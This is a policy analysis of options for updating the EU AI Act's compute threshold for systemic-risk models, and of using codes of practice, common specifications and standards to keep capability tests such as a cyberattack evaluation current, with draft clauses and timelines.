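Several techniques also weaken the link between training compute and capability. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, and the small model can gain much of the larger one's skill with a fraction of the compute. Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving a score, can add strong reasoning skills after the main training run. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) listed both as threats to the compute test in February 2025. A model can also do better by computing for longer when it answers a question. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that the Act's threshold does not count this inference compute. Drawing on work by Pistillo and Villalobos, it also lists other ways to get a very capable model below the threshold, such as fine-tuning a smaller model or reusing components of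 existing ones.

More compute does not always produce a better model. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet it did not perform markedly better in assessments than smaller models such as GPT-5. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would have been a poor guide at the time to which of these models deserved attention.

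Lowering the threshold would bring in many models of little concern. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, counts about 25 models above 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and 63 at the 10²⁴ level by the end of 2024. Erben and colleagues therefore treat a lower threshold as a last resort and would rather use other powers to deal with capable small models. Designation is the obvious option, but it requires the AI Office to find each model and justify a decision about it, which takes far more work than reading a notification. Raising the threshold therefore saves staff time only if the Office rarely needs to designate models that no longer meet it.

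### Replacing compute with capability criteria

Some critics reject the compute test altogether. Carey argues that it wrongly treats smaller models as safe and assumes that risk grows with compute. Carey adds that the threshold will always lag behind because it is based on past models. Carey mistakenly describes FLOP as a rate per second, but the argument does not depend on this. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, objects that one-dimensional compute thresholds depart from the Act's original principle of technological neutrality, under which rules should not favour one technical approach over another.

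Capability criteria would assess what a model can do, which matters more than its size. They would cover a small model that can break into company networks but not a large model with ordinary skills. The Commission could introduce such criteria through its power to supplement benchmarks and indicators.

But classifying models by benchmark would bring the problem of outdated tests into the law. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, opposes relying on benchmarks alone, because they become saturated and are replaced so often that providers would lack legal certainty. It supports compute as an imperfect measure for now, with a capability-based alternative as an option. Another advantage of compute is that the provider can estimate it before training. With a benchmark, the provider would not know whether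 the extra duties apply until the model exists, when it may already have planned the release.

Developers would also have a stronger incentive to make a model score badly on purpose than they do in an ordinary evaluation, because a low score would keep the model out of the category.

The most defensible change is therefore to raise the compute threshold moderately and add a capability test in the same delegated act. The higher threshold would exclude older models, while the test would cover small models that have become as capable as the leading ones. To limit uncertainty, the Commission could specify dated versions of a few tests, publish the scores that trigger classification and give each test an expiry date. The Commission would still need to replace the tests by delegated act every year or two, which is about as fast as the procedure allows.

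### What each option does to providers

A hypothetical provider has a model trained with 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and has not notified the Commission. A second provider notified the Commission in 2026 of a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Option | Model at 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Notified model at 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the line to 10²⁶ | Can grow tenfold before the presumption applies | Loses the presumption, but may still have high-impact capabilities |
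| Keep 10²⁵ | Has to notify after about 1% more training | Keeps its duties unless the Commission accepts an exception |
| Lower the line to 5 × 10²⁴ | Has to notify within two weeks | Keeps its duties |
| Add a capability test | May be covered without further training | Keeps its duties |
| Replace compute with a capability test | Depends on the test result | Depends on the test result |

Raising the threshold does not settle whether a model that has already been notified still counts as a systemic-risk model, because Article 51(1) covers any model with high-impact capabilities, whatever its compute. Under Article 52(5), a provider whose model was designated by the Commission can ask for a reassessment after six months, but the Act has no such procedure for a model that entered the category through its compute. The Commission has to keep its public list of systemic-risk models up to date,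 so removal from the list would be the clearest sign that a model has left the category. Until its model is removed, a cautious provider would keep up its incident reporting and security.

The Commission could avoid this uncertainty with a transitional rule:

> From 1 January 2028, the threshold in Article 51(2) is 10²⁶ FLOP. By that date, the Commission shall tell each provider that notified a model because of the former threshold whether the model remains classified, and shall give reasons if it does.

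Article 51(3) may not allow the Commission to include such a duty in a delegated act, but the Commission could make the same promise in a public statement.

If the threshold were lowered, providers would need time to prepare more than they would need information. A provider cannot set up evaluations, incident reporting and stronger security in the two weeks allowed for notification. Training runs usually last two to six months, so Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators publish the likely range of future thresholds in advance. A six-month delay between publication and application would let a provider finish a run it had planned under the old threshold.

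A predictable change also has a drawback, because providers can time their releases around it. If they know that the threshold will rise in January, a company with a model at 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP may wait until then to release it. This matters less when the Commission considers the rise safe anyway. A reduction is more of a concern, because providers would have a reason to release models before it took effect.

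### California's annual review

California's SB 53, a frontier AI law signed in September 2025, sets its compute threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's, and counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which exempts smaller companies from those duties without changing the compute threshold.

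The law requires California's Department of Technology to assess each year whether the law's definitions, including the threshold, still fit the technology. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. The department cannot change the threshold itself, so the legislature would have to pass another law. The European Commission can change the EU threshold more quickly, by delegated act, but the EU has no set date for reviewing it. Without any change to the Act, the Commission could publish its own annual assessment of the threshold and give reasons if it decides to leave the threshold unchanged.

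### Legal certainty and control

The Official Journal publishes both the threshold and the date from which it applies, so the threshold for any given date is easy to establish. A model's training compute is less certain, so a provider at 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP should keep its calculation, its hardware records and a list of the training it counted, in case it has to show years later why it did not notify.

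The presumption of conformity does not depend on the threshold, so the standard does not need a new citation when the threshold changes. A provider that enters the category can use the standard to show conformity from the day its duties begin, while a provider that leaves can still follow it, but only as good practice.

Article 51 contains no transitional rule, so providers' protection after a change depends entirely on the dates in the delegated act. If the Commission lowers the threshold, a provider that was below the old one has no right to stay outside the category.

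The Commission controls the content of the delegated act, subject to a veto by Parliament or Council and review by the EU courts. This gives the threshold a stronger democratic basis than a test chosen by JTC 21 or by the keeper of a catalogue. It also means that the threshold stays the same if the Commission does not act. A company that finds the threshold too low, or a civil society group that finds it too high, can submit comments on a draft but has no practical way to make the Commission write one.

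## Using codes of practice and common specifications as the faster layer

A standards committee can avoid amending its standard for every new benchmark by leaving the benchmark out. The standard would require a cyber evaluation, and a code of practice or common specification would name CyberChain-100 as the test to run. A delegated act could not name the test, although it can change which providers have to test their models. Codes of practice and common specifications are both quicker to change than a harmonised standard. Of the two, only a common specification gives a presumption of conformity, and the Commission has not yet met the conditions for adopting one for AI models.

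### A code written in eleven months

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice appeared on 10 July 2025. The AI Office organised the work and 13 independent scientists led the drafting. Over 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and governments commented on four versions, as Soder and Prović describe in *From Code to Compliance* (2025). The first two chapters, on transparency and copyright, apply to model providers in general. The third, on safety and security, is for providers of models with systemic risk.

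The process took only eleven months, mainly because the experts did not need the agreement of national delegations. They could collect objections, decide what to do about them and publish a new draft. The second draft came only five weeks after the first. Even so, the code missed the 2 May 2025 deadline in Article 56 of the AI Act by ten weeks.

On 1 August 2025, three weeks after publication, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the Member States, confirmed that the code was an adequate way to show compliance. Providers could therefore use it about a year after work began, compared with 41 months for EN 18286. The code's advantage is somewhat smaller than this comparison suggests, because a cited standard gives its users more legal benefit.

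The code is due for review at least every two years, and a simpler process for updating it has been promised. A standards committee could also choose to review its standards every two years, so the code's advantage depends on that simpler process. Soder and Prović wrote that the code's success would depend partly on creating mechanisms to update it. In late October 2026, Commitment 8 of the code still had the same three measures as in the 2025 text, so the AI Office does not seem to have reorganised the code since then.

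The current code would not replace CyberChain-100, because it does not specify any particular benchmark. It requires signatories to define risk thresholds in advance, evaluate their models at set points in development and decide whether to proceed, add safeguards or stop. A standard could include these process duties and evaluation methods just as well. To serve as the faster layer, the code would need a new part for the short-lived content, with its own releases.

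### What a signatory gains

Under Articles 53 and 55, a provider may rely on a code of practice "to demonstrate compliance" until a harmonised standard is published. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, so it has to demonstrate compliance with all its obligations by other adequate means. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to do the same for its transparency and copyright obligations.

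Suppose the AI Office doubts whether CyberChain-100 is still a good test. If a cited standard names the benchmark, the Office has to rebut the presumption of conformity. If only the code names it, the provider can present its adherence to the code as evidence, but the Office does not have to presume that the provider complies. The provider may have to explain why the test was good enough for its model.

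In practice the gap is narrower than it would be for high-risk systems, which national authorities supervise. The Commission alone enforces the obligations of model providers, and it has declared the code adequate. It could hardly fine a company for using a method it had endorsed and never criticised. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission must take a provider's commitments under a code into account when setting them. Soder and Prović expect companies that choose other ways to comply to face closer scrutiny, which makes the code the practical route for most companies.

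The adequacy assessment concerns the code as a whole, and a signatory can still apply it badly. The EU courts can also disagree with the Commission about what Article 55 requires. Soder and Prović therefore go too far when they write that the code should ensure legal certainty.

An update raises two further problems. The August 2025 assessment covered the July 2025 text, so the AI Office and the Board would have to assess a new release or state that their earlier finding extends to it. And a company that signed the 2025 text has not agreed to a stricter test added in 2028. The update procedure should specify whether signatories accept each release expressly, or automatically unless they object within a set period, such as 30 days. Soder and Prović report that the code's drafters expected the safety chapter to apply to only five to 15 providers at a time, so the AI Office could easily notify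 each of them and publish their answers.

The words "until a harmonised standard is published" create a more serious problem for combining a code with a standard. If CEN and CENELEC published a standard containing only the lasting duties, the words, read literally, could mean that providers may no longer rely on the code, even for cyber tests that the standard leaves out. "Published" could also refer to the release of the standard itself rather than its citation in the Official Journal, in which case providers would lose the code before they gained the presumption of conformity. For EN 18286, the gap between release and citation was 11 weeks.

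The better reading is that a cited standard replaces the code only for the obligations that the standard covers. Recital 117 of the Act refers to a standard that the AI Office has assessed as suitable for "the relevant obligations", and Article 56 requires the AI Office to encourage the adaptation of codes in light of emerging standards. There would be little point in adapting a code if a standard had just replaced all of it. But a recital cannot override an article, so the Commission should confirm this reading before anyone builds a layered system on it.

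### New readings of an unchanged text

The Commission can also change what providers do by revising its guidance on how it interprets the Act. Its July 2025 guidelines on the scope of the model obligations contain figures that are not in the Act. For example, a company that modifies somebody else's model generally becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the Commission lowered that threshold to a tenth, more companies would have to comply, without any change to the Act or the code.

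The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, does something similar for one part of the code, Commitment 8. This commitment requires providers to define and allocate four responsibilities for systemic risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Providers must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy risk culture. The report interprets these measures based on their wording, context and purpose, and draws on practice in other safety-critical industries. It ends with priorities for providers and a detailed checklist for allocating responsibilities.

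A checklist helps a company that has to write an organisation chart, but it can also make the requirement stricter. Suppose that in 2025 a company made one executive responsible for both ownership and assurance. The company could argue that it had allocated both tasks. An official who looks at the purpose of the measure could answer that nobody independent is checking the owner's work. If the AI Office adopted the official's view, the company's arrangement would become inadequate without any edit to the code, and it would be hard to identify the date on which this happened.

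The AI Office also brings signatories together in a Signatory Taskforce, which met in 2026, to discuss how to apply the code. The taskforce is probably the quickest way to deal with a faulty test, because the companies that run the test can compare results with the people who supervise them. However, it is the least suitable place to agree on a binding interpretation, because companies that did not sign, outside evaluators and consumer groups are not members, and a provider could not rely on an understanding reached in a meeting if an official later disputed it.

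EU law gives some protection against sudden changes in the Commission's views. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), a pipe cartel case, the Court of Justice held that the Commission limits its own discretion when it publishes rules on how it will act, and cannot depart from them without risking a breach of equal treatment or legitimate expectations. But the Court also let the Commission apply new guidelines on fines to earlier conduct, because the companies could reasonably have foreseen the change. AI providers know that evaluation practice changes quickly, so the Commission could argue that they too could reasonably have foreseen a change.

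A provider can therefore know which text of the code applies, but often not which interpretation of it. Formal guidelines are safer to rely on than an interpretive report, and both are safer than an official's remarks at a meeting. Undated interpretations also have the same weakness as undated references. The AI Office could remove much of the doubt by publishing a numbered list of interpretations, stating when each takes effect and whether it adds to what providers already had to do.

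### Common specifications under Article 41

Article 41, as adopted in 2024, lets the Commission adopt common specifications by implementing act, both for high-risk systems and for the obligations of model providers. The Commission must first have asked the European standardisation organisations for a harmonised standard, and one of four things must have happened:

- none of the organisations accepted the request
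- they did not deliver the standard by the deadline
- the standard does not sufficiently address concerns about fundamental rights
- the standard does not comply with the request

The Official Journal must also not already reference a harmonised standard covering the same requirements, and the Commission must not expect such a reference within a reasonable period. The Commission then informs the committee of national representatives under the standardisation regulation, consults the AI Act's advisory forum and puts a draft to a vote of the Member States. Unlike a delegated act, the measure does not have to wait three months for possible objections from Parliament and the Council.

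A provider that follows a common specification is presumed to conform to the requirements it covers, just as with a cited standard. But a common specification is less voluntary than a standard, because a provider that departs from it must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent. If the specification still named CyberChain-100 after every leading model had solved it, a provider using a harder test would have to prove that the harder test was as good. That should be easy, but it would mean extra paperwork for the more careful provider.

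When the Commission cites a harmonised standard on the same subject, it has to repeal the common specification or the overlapping part of it. Article 41 does not provide for a period in which both apply, so a provider relying on the common specification could lose its presumption of conformity on the day the new standard begins to confer one. The repealing act should therefore set an end date some months later and specify how to treat evaluations in progress.

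For model providers, this is still theoretical, because the Commission has not yet requested a standard for their obligations. Until it does, it also cannot adopt common specifications as a fallback.

Common specifications have many opponents. Kommerskollegium, the Swedish trade authority, asks in its 2025 policy brief *Common Specifications* who will draft them and whether the process will be open and based on consensus. Under World Trade Organization rules, technical regulations should build on international standards where these exist, but a common specification written inside the Commission may not do so. Copyright is also a problem. If a common specification reproduces an ISO text, anyone may be able to read for free a text that ISO sells.

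The copyright dispute had already affected ordinary standards. According to Kommerskollegium, the standards bodies had not submitted for citation any standard based on an ISO or IEC text since the Court of Justice ruled on public access in March 2024. If that continued, JTC 21 could adopt an international standard on model evaluation and still be unable to get it cited.

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have objected to a similar idea in cybersecurity. According to CADE's *European standards bodies push to keep cybersecurity certification tied to EU standards*, they accept specifications written by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, only as a last resort. They have an interest in this position, since each common specification replaces work they would otherwise do. But they are right that an agency or a Commission department does not automatically have a technical committee's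 expertise or hear the objections that a committee would.

According to Kommerskollegium, the Commission answered that companies suffer when standards are missing, because a manufacturer without one often has to pay an outside body to assess its product. The Commission also argued that reforming the standardisation system would come too late to solve the immediate problem. This argument is good where product laws require outside assessment in the absence of a standard, but it is weaker for general-purpose models, because Article 55 requires no such assessment and providers already have the code of practice.

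Parliament and Council have settled part of the dispute for other product laws. Under a deal of 9 June 2026, described in Ashton's *European product act*, the Commission may adopt common specifications without first requesting a standard, but only as a last resort. The Commission must attach a report on the alternatives that failed, and the power lasts 48 months. The deal also encourages the Commission to name any third parties involved in the drafting. Those safeguards would suit AI tests, where it matters a great deal who drafted a limit.

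### The proposal for a new standardisation regulation

The Commission presented its revision of Regulation 1025/2012 on 6 October 2026, after planning to do so on 30 September. According to 1848.nl's *Fiche* (2026), a Dutch government note, the proposal is COM(2026) 780 and would repeal the 2012 regulation. Ashton places it in a package known as the European Product Act, alongside reviews of the general framework for product rules and of market surveillance.

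The proposal took 21 months to prepare after it was announced in January 2025. The Commission consulted the public from September to December 2025 and finished its impact assessment at the end of May 2026. An internal quality board discussed the assessment on 17 June, according to KAN's *Another Roadmap for the Revision of the Standardization Regulation Takes Shape* (2026). The proposal is not yet law, so it does not yet help providers.

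Even the proposal's target of four years for an average standard is longer than EN 18286 took. Ashton reports that Orgalim, which represents technology industries, had asked for much more than the proposal offers: binding timelines of nine to 12 months for standardisation requests, shorter votes and no separate translation periods.

The proposal could matter more for who writes the technical content. It would let the Commission send requests to organisations other than CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. *Αναθεώρηση του Κανονισμού Τυποποίησης 1025/2012* (2026), from the Greek open-source organisation ΕΛ/ΛΑΚ, describes this as perhaps the most important change. Nieuws.nl's *EU-normen buiten Europa* (2026) reports that such an organisation could, in exceptional cases, be outside the EU, and lists AI among the sectors concerned. A specialised evaluation body could then draft a cyber test at the Commission's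 request, instead of hoping that a committee will refer to the body's own catalogue.

Common specifications would become a "targeted fallback measure", according to EUbusiness. The procedure differs from the one in the package that led to the June deal, and ΕΛ/ΛΑΚ warns that having two procedures would fragment the system further. A new general regulation would not by itself remove the conditions in Article 41, so if Parliament and Council want common specifications for AI models without a prior request, they should expressly amend that article.

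The measures the Commission has emphasised are for producing new standards, and none specifically offers a quick way to change one already cited. The provision on interim outputs comes closest. If the final wording gives such outputs legal value, CEN and CENELEC might use it to issue a new cyber test as a technical specification.

ΕΛ/ΛΑΚ also reports a duty to publish a list of all participants in developing each standard. This would partly address the complaints about secrecy in JTC 21.

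### When to request standards for models

The Commission has chosen to test the code first and request standards for general-purpose models later. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*, reported that this could leave companies without legal certainty until at least 2030. That date is plausible, because a request sent in December 2026 would lead to a citation in May 2030 if the work took as long as it did for EN 18286. If the Commission waited for the code's first review in the summer of 2027, the citation would come around the end of 2030 if the work took equally long, or in the summer of 2031 if it took the average four years.

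Signatories have an official text that the Commission has found adequate, so it is too strong to say they are "without legal certainty". However, they have no rule that puts the burden of proof on the Commission.

There is a good case for waiting. Providers and the AI Office still have little experience with the code. Incident reports and the model reports that providers submit to the AI Office should show which evaluations predicted real problems. A committee that starts before this evidence is available may turn current practices into requirements that take years to remove. Few people understand frontier evaluations, and JTC 21 still has several standards for high-risk AI systems to finish. In the meantime, Parliament and Council may create better instruments, including requests to specialist bodies.

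The reason to start now is that standards take a long time. A request sent today would not produce a citation before 2030, by which time the AI Office would have more than three years of enforcement experience. The committee would receive most of the evidence while it was still drafting, so waiting for complete evidence would only delay the standard. A request would also give the Commission an option it does not have now, which is to adopt a common specification if the standards bodies refuse the request or miss the deadline.

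Bertuzzi notes that technical advances could make the standards irrelevant before they are published. This objection is strong against a standard full of benchmarks, but weaker against one that covers record keeping, the independence of evaluators or the power to stop a release. The Commission could therefore request a standard for those lasting duties now and leave specific tests and limits to the code of practice. It should state this division in the request, because a standard without the tests might otherwise fail its assessment as incomplete.

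The drawback of splitting the work this way is that providers would get a presumption of conformity for the parts of the law that are easiest to comply with, while the hard question of whether a particular cyber test was good enough would remain open. That is still better than a presumption based on a test everybody knows is useless.

### The cyberattack clause in two documents

The standard would keep the duty and leave out the test:

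> **Clause 7.3** Before releasing a model, the provider shall test whether the model can carry out a multi-step cyberattack without human help. Before testing, the provider shall record which test it will use, the score that triggers the safeguards in Clause 9, and its reasons for both. This clause does not determine whether the chosen test reflects the state of the art.

The mapping annex should repeat the last sentence, so that nobody mistakes the presumption for approval of the test. The test itself would go into a separate part of the code, which the AI Office would publish in numbered releases:

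> **Cyber test, release 4, published on 1 March 2028.** For a model released on or after 1 June 2028, Signatories will run CyberChain-200, release 1.0. If the model solves 60 or more of the 200 tasks, they will apply the safeguards in Clause 9 of the harmonised standard. A refusal counts as a solved task. A Signatory that began its evaluation before 1 March 2028 may still use release 3 for a model released before 1 September 2028. Release 4 expires on 1 September 2029. If no later release then applies, Signatories will apply the safeguards to every new model.

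A company that started testing with CyberChain-100 on 20 February can rely on that test for a model it releases on 15 July. If it started on 10 March, it has to run CyberChain-200. The expiry date also puts pressure on the AI Office, because signatories will complain if the Office does not publish a successor.

The Commission could put the same test into a common specification once it had met the conditions in Article 41. The table gives estimates of how many months replacing CyberChain-100 would take by each route, assuming evaluators have already tried out the new benchmark and the first version of the code's test part or the common specification exists. Neither route has a precedent for AI tests.

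| Stage | Code of practice | Common specification |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | 1–2 | 2–3 |
| Consultation | 1 | 1–2 |
| Adequacy assessment, or vote by Member States | 1 | 1–2 |
| Adoption and publication | Included above | 1 |
| **Total** | **3–4** | **5–8** |

A code of practice and common specifications are both faster than a separate test part of a standard, which takes 11.5 to 15 months. The code is about as fast as a standard that lets providers switch, without asking anyone, to any test that meets fixed criteria, but under the code a provider has to wait for the AI Office before switching.

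| Question | Standard plus code | Common specification |
|---|---|---|
| Which text applies on a given date? | The cited standard and the current release of the code; interpretations may be harder to date | The version in force in the Official Journal |
| Does the presumption cover the newer test? | No; it covers only the duties in the standard | Yes, from the date on which the amended specification applies |
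| How long does protection last after a change? | As long as the release allows, six months in the example | Until the date in the amending or repealing act |
| Who controls the content? | The AI Office and the experts it invites, with signatories free to leave | The Commission, with a vote by Member States |

Signatories can leave the code, which limits how strict it can become. If CyberChain-200 would trigger expensive safeguards for one company's model, that company can withdraw and argue that a different test is adequate. The AI Office should then compare the two tests in public, or the other signatories will doubt that staying was worthwhile. A common specification avoids this problem because a provider that departs from it has to prove equivalence, but it gives the Commission the power to write the test, interpret it and fine those who fail to follow it. Before using that power for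 something as contestable as a cyber limit, the Commission should at least publish who drafted the test, what the evaluators objected to and why it chose 60 tasks instead of 50 or 80.
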